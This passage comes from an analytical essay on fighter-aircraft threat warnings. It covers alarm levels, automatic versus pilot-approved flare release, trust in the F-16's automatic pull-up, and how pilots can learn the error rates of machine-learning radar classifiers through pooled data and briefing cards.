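| Three levels: acted on | 16 of 16 | 12 of 18 | 1 of 34 | 29 of 68 |

The graded alarms reduced needless repairs, but did not detectably reduce the number of faulty containers that students let pass. They also did not improve the students' arithmetic. Students with three levels made the fewest wrong decisions, but they mostly acted on red and amber and ignored yellow. Wiczorek and colleagues therefore suspected that the students had used the system as a simple alarm with a stricter threshold, and that this threshold had produced the benefit.

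The same Berlin laboratory later tested that suspicion with another 60 students, some of whom had a single alarm with the stricter threshold. About 69% of its alerts were true, and the students using it acted on them consistently. They let fewer faulty containers pass than any other group, even though their alarm missed the most. In this experiment, two levels of alert had no statistically reliable advantage over one level with the low threshold.

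A strict single alarm can therefore work better than a graded one, but it may not for missile warnings. Nearly a third of the containers were faulty, so engineers could make most alerts true and still detect most faults. When threats are rare, a threshold strict enough to make even half the alerts true may miss many missiles. In the earlier example, it missed 29 in 100.

Wickens and Colcombe also found no benefit from graded alerts in their cockpit traffic experiments. Their alert levels indicated how closely two aircraft would pass, which is not quite the same as the likelihood of a conflict, so the result is only indirect evidence about likelihood alarms.

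Together, the tests support adding a second alert level if it leads to a different response that crews have practised. For a radar warning, a weak alert could mean comparing the symbol with the briefed map, and a strong one could mean turning away. Crews seldom have time to check a missile warning, so a weak alert needs an immediate response that has little downside, such as releasing a few flares. The system could also respond automatically and sound the tone only for strong alerts, sparing the pilot 80 of the 100 alerts in the example. But releasing six flares at each of those 80 alerts would use up 480, so this works only if weak alerts are rare or the response doesn't use up supplies.

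### Manual, consent-based and automatic release

In the 1990s, the US Air Force adopted the ALQ-213, a controller that combined information from an aircraft's separate warning and jamming systems. Pilots still operated those systems by hand. Aerospace Manufacturing and Design, a trade magazine, describes a later upgrade that lets the pilot turn a knob to have the controller run them all. If the controller detects an immediate threat, it can then release chaff and flares without further action from the pilot.

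Consent-based release lies between these two arrangements. The system chooses a response and the pilot approves it with one press. The time the pilot takes to approve matters a great deal against shoulder-launched missiles. Suppose the MWS takes one second to declare a missile, and the flares must leave at least one and a half seconds before impact. A missile fired from one kilometre away arrives in three seconds, so the pilot has only half a second to decide. From three kilometres, the pilot has about four and a half seconds. The delays in the next table are also invented.

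| | Manual | Consent-based | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay between the alert and the flares | 2.5 seconds | 1 second | 0.1 second |
| Closest launch it can counter | about 2 km | about 1.25 km | about 800 m |
| Effect of a false alarm | It interrupts the pilot, and uses flares if the pilot responds. | It interrupts the pilot, who can save the flares by refusing. | It uses flares every time. |
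| What the pilot must still watch | The alert, the threat and the flares left | The request for approval and the flares left | The mode setting, the flares left and whether to turn as well |

Manual release at this speed would be too late for almost all the shots observers recorded in Iraq. Consent-based release would cover the more distant shots, but only if pilots respond quickly. In Dixon and colleagues' gauge experiment, people with the false-alarm-prone aid took about 1.3 seconds longer to respond than people with a perfect one. If false alarms added the same delay here, consent-based release would counter only missiles fired from beyond about 1.9 kilometres, hardly better than manual release.

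Requiring the pilot's approval is also useful only if it helps distinguish false alarms from real threats. A pilot who knows that the aircraft has just passed a refinery, or that a wingman has just released flares, may have good reason to refuse a response. A pilot who refuses after looking out and seeing nothing will also reject responses to real missiles. If pilots approve every request by habit, asking them delays the response without filtering out false alarms.

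A designer can have the system release flares after a second unless the pilot objects. This takes about as long as asking for approval, but still protects a pilot who is too busy to answer. It suits missiles fired from longer range, and cases in which the pilot knows what is causing the false alarms.

In a NATO paper, Taylor, Brown and Dickson consider a more general system, a "Safety Net" for fast-jet pilots who become disoriented or lose awareness of the situation. It would monitor the pilot's behaviour and bodily signs, and would assist or take control until the pilot could resume it. A defensive system could similarly switch to automatic release when the pilot is overloaded. It would need to switch before the attack, because waiting to see whether the pilot responds to a missile alert uses up the time that automatic release is meant to save.

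When release is automatic, frequent false alarms can empty the dispensers, especially if the system mistakes its own flares for missiles, as the F-35's did. Flares released at night also show people on the ground where the aircraft is. A laser jammer such as the Apache's avoids most of these problems because it uses up nothing, so there is a strong case for automatic jamming even when many alerts are false.

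Designers can also automate only part of the response. The system can release flares at once and leave the turn to the pilot, who knows about the ground below, the rest of the formation and the attack in progress. The pilot then needs a signal showing that flares have been released and why. Otherwise the pilot may assume the system has dealt with the missile and skip a turn needed for the flares to work.

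False alarms made the F-16 pilots in Cafarelli and Hansman's study prefer less automation. If a squadron fits automatic release to a sensor with many false alarms, its pilots may therefore switch the automatic release off.

### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The F-16 also has an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which takes control of the whole aircraft, not just the flare dispenser, if it is about to hit the ground. It rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. Its designers meant it for pilots who are overloaded, disoriented or unconscious, and aimed for a system that would have prevented up to 98% of past accidents of this kind.

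Pilots dislike losing control of the aircraft needlessly, so the designers made the system act only when 1.5 seconds remain to start a recovery that would avoid the ground. Koltai, Ho and colleagues report in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* that the Air Force chose this figure by having test pilots fly towards terrain and rate their anxiety as the remaining time shrank. In interviews, pilots said the system did not act before they would have pulled up themselves, which made them more confident that it would not interfere with a mission.

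Koltai and colleagues studied 15 test pilots who had flown with Auto-GCAS, using questionnaires, interviews and observation. Eleven drew how their trust had changed relative to what they thought the system could do. Most trusted it too little at first, and with experience came close to the right level of trust but remained slightly sceptical. On a ten-level scale of automation, 64% were comfortable with level seven, at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the person what it did. The pilots with the least experience of Auto-GCAS chose the lowest levels.

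These results show that fighter pilots can accept a system that takes control of the aircraft. They are weaker evidence about pilots in ordinary squadrons, because the participants had helped to develop or test the system, and the study took place before the Air Force put it into service. The participants also respected the engineers who built the system, and some said this had made them trust it before they flew with it. Pilots who had no part in developing the system and don't know its engineers may trust it less at first.

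Trust also brought a risk that pilots would fly closer to the ground. Three of the 15 pilots said that Auto-GCAS would change how people fly, and one said he flew lower more comfortably with it. Other pilots disagreed about a display in which two arrowheads move towards each other and meet when the automatic pull-up begins. The display warned pilots in time to recover by themselves, but they might also be tempted to use it to judge how low they could fly. Pilots from developmental testing mostly wanted it off by default, while those from operational testing mostly wanted it on.

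Missile warnings could lead pilots to take similar risks. A pilot who believes that automatic flares will defeat any missile may fly closer to a known battery. A pilot who sees a display counting down to an automatic release may also delay a turn.

### Why a missile warning cannot always wait

Auto-GCAS avoids most needless interventions by waiting until the last moment to act, because a pilot who dives towards a hill on purpose normally pulls up before then. A fire that resembles a missile does not go away while the MWS waits, though observing it for longer may help the MWS to reject it.

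The last safe moment is also much easier to calculate for a collision with the ground than for a missile hit. The aircraft's speed, height and direction are known, and so is the manoeuvre that will save it. An MWS has only a rough estimate of the time to impact. If the missile's motor burns out, its light fades and an ultraviolet sensor may lose the missile altogether. A system that waited for the last moment could then have no target to respond to.

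How long an MWS can wait before releasing flares depends on how far away the missile was fired. With the delays assumed earlier, a missile fired from five kilometres leaves more than eight seconds between the alert and the last useful moment for flares. The system could use a few of those seconds to gather evidence. Waiting might also make the flares more effective, since flares released too early can burn out before the missile is close. A missile fired from one kilometre leaves half a second, and one fired from 500 metres leaves none. The MWS often cannot tell at first whether a missile is near or far, because a weak motor nearby can look as bright as a strong one far away.

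An automatic pull-up is also easier for a pilot to judge than an automatic flare release. The pilot can usually see how close the ground was, but can seldom tell whether the flares were needed. The test pilots came to trust Auto-GCAS through experience that missile warnings rarely provide, so a squadron should not expect flying hours alone to build the same trust in those warnings.

| Choice | When it suits | How it fails | How the failure shows |
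|---|---|---|---|
| One alert level | Crews have one drilled response and no time to check. | Many false alarms make pilots slow or unresponsive. | Delays lengthen, and some alerts get no response. |
| Two alert levels | Each level has its own practised response. | Pilots ignore weak alerts or wait for strong ones. | Pilots respond to a missile only after its alert becomes strong. |
| Manual release | The threat is slow or distant, or the pilot knows more than the system. | Flares leave too late for a close shot. | In the simulator, hits increase as launch range shrinks. |
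| Consent-based release | A few seconds remain, and the pilot can recognise common false alarms. | Pilots approve by habit, or are too busy to answer. | Pilots approve even obvious false alarms, or requests expire unanswered. |
| Automatic release | Shots are close, and flares are plentiful or a laser does the jamming. | False alarms use up the flares, or pilots switch to manual. | Aircraft return with empty dispensers from quiet sorties, or with the mode switch moved. |
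| Automatic action at the last moment | The system can calculate that moment, and a late response still works. | It acts too late, or pilots take more risks because of it. | Recordings show late releases, or aircraft flying closer to the danger than before. |

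## Learning the error profile of an AI threat assessment

Test pilots learned to trust the F-16's automatic pull-up by flying with it and seeing how close the ground was each time it acted. Aircraft makers are now flying machine-learning models that identify the source of a signal or help to judge how dangerous it is, and these are harder to get to know. Engineers train such a model on many labelled examples of radar signals instead of writing its rules one by one. A training program adjusts the numbers inside the model until it labels most of the examples correctly. Because the model's errors depend on those examples, an analyst cannot trace a wrong identification to one faulty entry, as they often can with a threat library.

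### AI systems that have flown

In December 2024, an F-16 flew near Tucson, Arizona, with what Raytheon (2025) calls the first AI-powered radar warning receiver (RWR) for a fighter of its generation. The company adds a graphics processor to its existing receivers so that they can run AI models from several developers next to the sensor. Raytheon claims the system ranks threats with almost no delay and will help crews survive. It describes the flights as successful but does not report how many radars the receiver encountered or how many it identified correctly.

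Lockheed Martin (2026) reports that an AI model on an F-35 identified ambiguous emitters (sources of radio signals, such as radars) during a flight in Nevada and showed its answer on the pilot's display. After the flight, engineers used an automated tool to label new emitters, retrained the model within minutes and loaded it for the next flight. The company claims that the model helped the pilot understand the situation and decide faster. Breaking Defense's *Lockheed test-flies F-35 with artificial intelligence to quickly ID unknown contacts* (2026) notes that Lockheed paid for the project itself and gave few details in its announcement of how the AI works.

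BAE Systems, which makes the F-15's new warning and jamming suite, also describes some of the suite's functions as "cognitive". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the term means using AI or machine learning to analyse signals and choose the best way to jam or deceive a radar. BAE says that the suite responded rapidly to unfamiliar threats in a 2023 exercise. Even if it did, successful jamming is weak evidence that the suite's warnings are accurate, because a jamming signal may work against a radar that the suite has misidentified.

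Other AI systems control the aircraft. In May and June 2025, a Swedish Gripen E flew three times with Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing. In engagements beyond visual range against a Gripen flown by a human pilot, Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and signalled to the pilot on board when to fire simulated missiles. According to TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025), testers varied the starting distance, speed and angle of approach, and sometimes switched off the data from outside controllers. Helsing (2025) claims that Centaur already controls aircraft at a human level in complex missions, but three flights cannot establish this.

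Saab, which makes the Gripen, has since flown its own agent, as Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* reports. Shephard Media's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems* adds that the company expects operational testing or use within months. In the United States, the experimental X-62 carried out 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a live target in eight flights, using data from an operational sensor, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Sensor-driven AI air intercept demo deemed successful* (2026), which does not give the number of failed attempts. The US Air Force and the research agency DARPA are also flying F-16s that can carry AI, under human supervision (D'Urso, 2026, *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification*).

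An AI agent that flies the aircraft also has to assess threats, but the pilot may see only the resulting manoeuvre. A false alarm might look like a needless turn, and a miss like steady flight towards a missile battery. A pilot who does not know why the aircraft turned cannot tell whether the turn was a response to a correct alarm or a false one.

None of these public accounts gives a false alarm rate or a miss rate. Developers may have measured both and kept them secret, since an enemy could use them. The flights show that the software can run on a fighter and use its sensors, but a pilot cannot tell from them how often an alert will be correct.

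### How a learned classifier makes mistakes

Instead of comparing a signal with stored limits, as a threat library does, a learned classifier combines the signal's measured properties and often gives each known radar a raw score. A common formula then turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

Here *zᵢ* is the raw score of radar *i*, and *pᵢ* is the confidence that the signal comes from that radar.

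This formula can produce high confidence for a signal unlike anything in the training examples. Suppose a classifier is trained to recognize three radars, and a clear signal from the first gets raw scores of 6, 2 and 1. The formula gives 97.6% confidence in the first radar. A signal from a radar that resembles none of the three then gets −4, −8 and −9. The gaps between the scores are the same, so the formula again gives 97.6%, and the pilot sees the new radar confidently identified as the first one.

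Designers can reduce this problem by having the system label a signal "unknown" when even its highest raw score falls below a threshold. If the threshold is too high, known threats appear as unknown, and if it is too low, the system gives unfamiliar radars the names of known ones. Some unfamiliar radars will score highly by chance, and this check cannot catch them.

Even on familiar signals, the confidence figure depends on how common threats were in the training data. Suppose half the training signals were hostile, and 90% of the signals that the model scored at 90% came from hostile radars. A hostile radar's signal is then nine times as likely as a harmless one's to get that score. If only one signal in 100 is hostile where the squadron flies, the odds are 9 to 99, so about 8% of signals with that score are hostile. The display still shows 90% unless engineers adjust it for the region.

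Errors also cluster where the training examples were few or unrepresentative. A hypothetical classifier might give false alarms for 1% of harmless signals over land and 11% near busy shipping lanes. If a tenth of the test signals came from shipping lanes, the overall rate would be 2%, which would be far too low an estimate for a squadron that patrols a coast. A library can have local weaknesses too, but an analyst can often predict them by comparing its entries with the radars in the area.

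Retraining a model can change how it labels any signal, including those from radars it was already trained on. Suppose the old and new versions each misidentify 50 of 1,000 recorded signals, but only 20 of the errors are the same. Both versions are 95% accurate, but the new one has corrected 30 errors and introduced 30 others. A pilot who had memorised the old version's errors would therefore distrust 30 correct identifications and trust 30 wrong ones.

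This is a drawback of the fast updates that Lockheed demonstrated. A squadron that meets a new radar would clearly like its aircraft to recognise it by the next day. For older aircraft, the usual process of collecting signals, analysing them and sending out new mission data can take months, although Breaking Defense reports that it now takes hours for a growing number of systems. Retraining in minutes removes one delay, but someone still has to check the result, because the model will learn the mistake if the automated tool mislabels the new radar.

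Engineers can check for new errors quickly by replaying thousands of old recordings through the updated model. They can test it much less on the new radar, because they may have only a few recordings of that radar. If the model identifies all 13 available recordings correctly, it could still miss as many as about one such signal in five, at the 95% confidence level used earlier. Engineers must also test with recordings they did not use for retraining, since a model usually does better on examples it has learned from.

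### When two sources share an error

Modern fighters fuse data from several sensors and aircraft into one picture, in which each symbol may be based on more than one source. Pilots naturally have more confidence in a threat that two sources report. The right amount of extra confidence depends on whether the sources' errors are independent.

Suppose each of two sources gives a false alarm for 10% of harmless events. If their errors are independent, both do so for 10% of 10%, or 1%. If the errors have a correlation of *ρ*, where zero means independent and one means that the sources always err together, the chance that both give a false alarm is

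f² + ρf(1 − f)

where *f* is the false alarm rate of each source. With a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 5.5%. False agreement is more than five times as common, although neither source has become any worse.

The next table assumes that each source also detects 90% of threats, that the same correlation applies to misses, and that one event in 100 is a threat. A single source then has a positive predictive value (PPV) of about 8%.

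| | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both give a false alarm for a harmless event | 1% | 5.5% |
| Both miss a threat | 1% | 5.5% |
| PPV when both give an alert | 45% | 14% |

An independent second source raises the PPV from 8% to 45%, while a correlated one raises it only to 14%. Correlation also makes it less reassuring when neither source warns, because both miss one threat in 18 instead of one in 100.

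Sources can share errors for several reasons. An AI model that identifies radars from the RWR's measurements will repeat any mistakes in sorting the pulses. Two aircraft with the same version of a model can make the same errors, as can two with the same threat library. Different models can also share errors if engineers trained them on the same recordings. Lockheed describes the F-35 model's identification as independent, but the public description does not establish whether the model errs independently of the aircraft's other software.

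A radar and an infrared camera are less likely to share an error, since they measure different things. An enemy can still deceive both with a decoy that transmits like a missile battery and gives off heat. A display that shows only how many sources agree hides these differences, so it would be better to show which sensors contributed.

Analysts can measure shared errors from recordings of harmless events. In 1,000 such events, the two sources in the example would both give a false alarm about 10 times if their errors were independent and about 55 times if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. That difference is large enough to detect in one good set of recordings, but a pilot would hardly notice it from the cockpit.

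### How many encounters a pilot would need

Suppose a pilot wants to learn from experience whether an AI's alerts are true 80% of the time or only 50%. After ten alerts with known outcomes, a sensible rule is to assume 80% if at least seven were true, and 50% otherwise. This rule gives the wrong answer about one time in eight if the actual figure is 80%, and about one time in six if it is 50%. Waiting for more alerts before deciding makes both errors less likely.

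| Alerts with known outcomes | True alerts needed to assume 80% | Wrong if the PPV is 80% | Wrong if the PPV is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 12% | 17% |
| 20 | 14 | 9% | 6% |
| 30 | 20 | 3% | 5% |

A pilot seldom learns whether an alert was true. If the AI gives one alert every two flight hours and the pilot finds out the truth about one in five, 30 known outcomes take 300 hours. If engineers retrain the model between sorties, they could replace it many times in that period. The pilot would then have learned the average error profile of several versions, possibly none of which is still in use.

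The two rates in this example are also unusually easy to tell apart. When threats are rare, a pilot might need to know whether the PPV is 0.5% or 5%, because the higher figure can justify a response that does much more harm if the alert is false. Ten alerts in a row would all be false 95% of the time at a PPV of 0.5% and 60% of the time at 5%, so most pilots would see only false alerts from either system, even though the two systems call for different responses.

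Known outcomes may also be a biased sample. A wingman or ground controller can often explain a false alarm by identifying the friendly radar that caused it, while a true alert more often remains in doubt. Suppose half the alerts are true, and the pilot learns the outcome of 60% of the false ones but only 20% of the true ones. Only 25% of the alerts with known outcomes would then be true, and more flying would make the pilot more confident in that wrong figure.

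Misses are even harder to learn from. A pilot would need about 180 real threats to tell a miss rate of 5% from one of 10%, with about a 10% chance of error either way. The number is large partly because the two rates are close, but the difference matters because one system misses twice as many threats as the other. At one threat per 100 flight hours, 180 threats would take 18,000 hours, more than a pilot could fly in several careers. Even at one threat every five hours, they would take 900 hours.

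The pilot would also have to discover every miss. If half of them go unnoticed, a system that misses 10% of threats appears to miss about 5%, however long the pilot flies with it. Someone has to search for the unnoticed misses, usually by comparing the aircraft's recordings with those of other aircraft or ground receivers.

A squadron can learn much faster than one pilot by pooling the outcomes of its warnings. With ten known outcomes, the margin of error around a positive predictive value of 50% is about 31 percentage points. With 240 outcomes from 24 pilots, it falls to about six. Pooling works only if the aircraft used the same software and flew in similar conditions. If all 24 pilots met the same coastal radar, the squadron would still know little about how the system responds to other emitters.

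Simulators can show pilots dozens of alerts in an afternoon and give them the correct answer each time. This is a good way to teach the conditions in which errors occur, provided that the simulator runs the same version of the AI on realistic signals. However, simulated sorties contain far more threats than real ones, so pilots need a briefing to learn how often alerts are true in real flights.

### What happens when someone tells operators the error rate

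The closest test of such a briefing involved sonar rather than radar. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (2021), Knocton, Hunter and colleagues had 70 people, mostly students, search sonar images of the seabed for mines. An automated aid drew a rectangle around anything it classed as a mine. The researchers ran the aid at two settings, both with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 and an overall accuracy of 83%. They told half the participants about the false alarm rate before each set of images.

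| Results of the aid over 100 images, 50 with a mine | Low false alarm setting | High false alarm setting |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 6 | 12 |
| Misses | 11 | 5 |
| Share of alerts that were true (PPV) | 87% | 79% |
| Share of silences that were correct (NPV) | 80% | 88% |

Participants who knew the false alarm rate trusted the aid more and kept about the same threshold for reporting a mine at both settings. The uninformed participants reported mines more readily when the aid gave more false alarms, so they apparently let its alerts influence them without realising how it had changed. A pilot might react the same way to an AI that starts giving more alerts after an update.

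However, the information did not help participants distinguish mines from other objects. Both groups were equally good at it, and at the high false alarm setting they did worse with the aid (average accuracy of 81% and 82%) than in their second session without it (84%). Most people could have done about as well by copying the aid. The benefit of the briefing was therefore steadier behaviour and more trust, and more trust is useful only if people had trusted the aid too little.

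The wording of the briefing may have made it less useful. The script gave the false alarm rate as 24% or 12% of the trials, but those were the rates for images without a mine, and the rates across all images were 12% and 6%. The script also described misses only in general terms and gave neither the PPV nor the NPV. A clearer briefing might have helped more, but Knocton and colleagues did not test one.

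A fixed figure also goes out of date when the system changes, and people may be slow to adapt. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) studied this online with 80 people in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*. Participants judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange squares, saw an automated recommendation, and could then change their answer. Over 300 images, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants knew the aid was sometimes wrong, but not that its accuracy was changing.

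People's stated trust hardly changed in either group, and their use of the advice followed its quality only weakly. From the first set of images to the last, the aid's accuracy changed by 50 percentage points, but the share of disagreements in which people deferred to the aid rose by only roughly 10 points in one group and fell by roughly 15 in the other. Neither trend was statistically significant by itself, although the difference between the groups was. At 50% accuracy, the recommendation was no better than chance, yet people still followed it often enough to harm their results.

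Holland and colleagues suspect that feedback would have helped their participants, who never learned which of their answers were right. But they could at least compare the advice with their own first impression. A pilot who has no independent view of a distant radar is less likely to notice that an update has made the identifications worse.

Explaining each alert may be a poor substitute for describing the system's errors in advance. Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, tested explanations with 126 people who had to find the one hostile ship among six on a simple display. An imperfect aid highlighted the ship most likely to be hostile, and half the participants also saw a statement explaining why. The aid made people faster and more accurate, but the explanations had little effect. Patton and colleagues note that people may ignore explanations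 because reading them competes with the task, which would be an even greater problem for a pilot with a few seconds to respond.

### First impressions in an F-16 simulator

Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, tested an AI recommendation much closer to a threat warning. Fourteen experienced military pilots and 14 people with almost no flying experience sat in an F-16 simulator and used four drones to attack enemy air defences. In each of four missions, a tablet showed five tracks that were either real targets or decoys, with a confidence score that combined the drones' sensor data. A score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack. Participants could also check each drone's data, and after each decision they learned whether they had been right.

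All the scores were accurate in one mission and misleading in another. In a third, the first three were accurate and the last two were misleading, and in the fourth, this order was reversed. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants' trust averaged 3.8 in the two missions that started with accurate scores and 2.4 in the two that started with misleading ones. Trust did not differ significantly between the mission with accurate scores throughout and the one where only the early scores were accurate. Scielzo and Lin conclude that early accuracy anchored trust for the rest of a mission, although a new mission reset it.

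The experiment does not quite prove that participants anchored on the AI's early scores. The mission that began well had three accurate scores out of five, while the one that began badly had two, so participants may have responded to whether most scores were accurate rather than to their order. The paper's text and its table of missions also give different patterns for two missions, though the trust ratings make sense only with the version in the text. Anchoring remains plausible, and it would be dangerous with an AI whose errors cluster. For example, a system might work perfectly on the way to the target, then fail near it because the signals there are unfamiliar.

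Participants also followed more recommendations and identified more tracks correctly in the missions that started well, partly because they received better advice. They learned the correct answers within minutes, but a pilot in combat may never learn them, so real pilots would probably adjust even less well during a mission.

### Whether distrust spreads from one system to another

A pilot who notices an error in the AI's assessment may start to doubt the radar warning receiver, the missile warning system and everything else on the display. Geels-Blair and colleagues call this spread of distrust contagion. In *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (2013), they used a simulated aviation task to study how false alarms and misses affect people's compliance and reliance through contagion. Other researchers call a similar effect "pull-down", because one bad component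 pulls down trust in the good ones.

Fighter pilots did not show this effect in a more realistic test. Lyons and colleagues, from the US Air Force and two contractors, had 13 experienced pilots in a cockpit simulator monitor four drones for errors and choose one for a strike. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) reports that one drone was unreliable in four of the six scenarios. The unreliable drone increased the pilots' workload but did not significantly reduce their trust in the other three. Giving the drones different kinds of names and suggesting that they had different capabilities had no clear effect.

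With only 13 pilots, the study could easily have missed a moderate loss of trust, and Lyons told Dolan that others need to replicate it. The task also made it easy to tell which drone had made an error, since the pilots' job was to watch each one for errors. A fused display may not allow this. If a false symbol comes from the AI's classification but looks like any other symbol, the pilot cannot tell which system was at fault and has more reason to doubt them all.

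This suggests marking AI identifications differently from those of the RWR's library, so that pilots can tell which system to distrust. The marking would have to be visible at a glance, and a squadron should test it in a simulator, because different names did little for the drone pilots. But the marking should not make the two systems seem more independent than they are. If faulty RWR antennas are causing the AI's errors, pilots are right to doubt both.

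### What a briefing card should state

The software changes before pilots can learn an AI's error profile from their own alerts, so someone has to measure it and tell them. A briefing card should give the share of alerts that are true in the area where the pilot will fly, because a pilot given only a false alarm rate would have to work out the base rate. "One alert in five is true" is also harder to misread than "24% false alarms", which could mean 24% of all alerts, of all signals or of only the harmless signals.

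The card needs a separate entry for misses, including the number of tests it is based on. It should also state the conditions in which each kind of error occurs and which sources are likely to be wrong together. The entries below are invented examples for an AI that identifies radars.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Software and region | Version 14, northern region. Do not use this card with any other version. |
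| What it cannot detect | Heat-seeking missiles, and radars that are not transmitting. |
| What an alert is worth here | About one hostile identification in five is true. In the last region it was one in two. |
| What silence is worth | It misses about one known hostile radar in 20. For the type added this week it missed none in 13 tests, so it could still miss one in five. |
| Where false alarms cluster | Near the ferry route, where it mistakes ships' radars for a missile battery. |
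| Where misses cluster | Radars that transmit for less than two seconds. |
| What the confidence figure means | In this region, about six in ten identifications shown at 90% were right. |
| Which sources share its errors | The RWR, and any wingman with the same software. The infrared camera is a better check. |
| What to do | At a launch warning, defend at once. At a search warning, compare the position with the briefed map. |
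| What changed since the last version | Fewer false alarms from airliners, but more from ships. |

Pilots should study the card listing the model's ten types of error in the briefing before take-off and practise their responses, because they cannot consult it with a missile seven seconds away. Instructors can help pilots remember the entries by showing an example of each error in the simulator, such as a ferry that the model mistakes for a missile battery or a brief transmission that produces no symbol. If engineers retrain the model overnight and there is no time to repeat the tests, the morning's card should state that the model's error rates are unknown.
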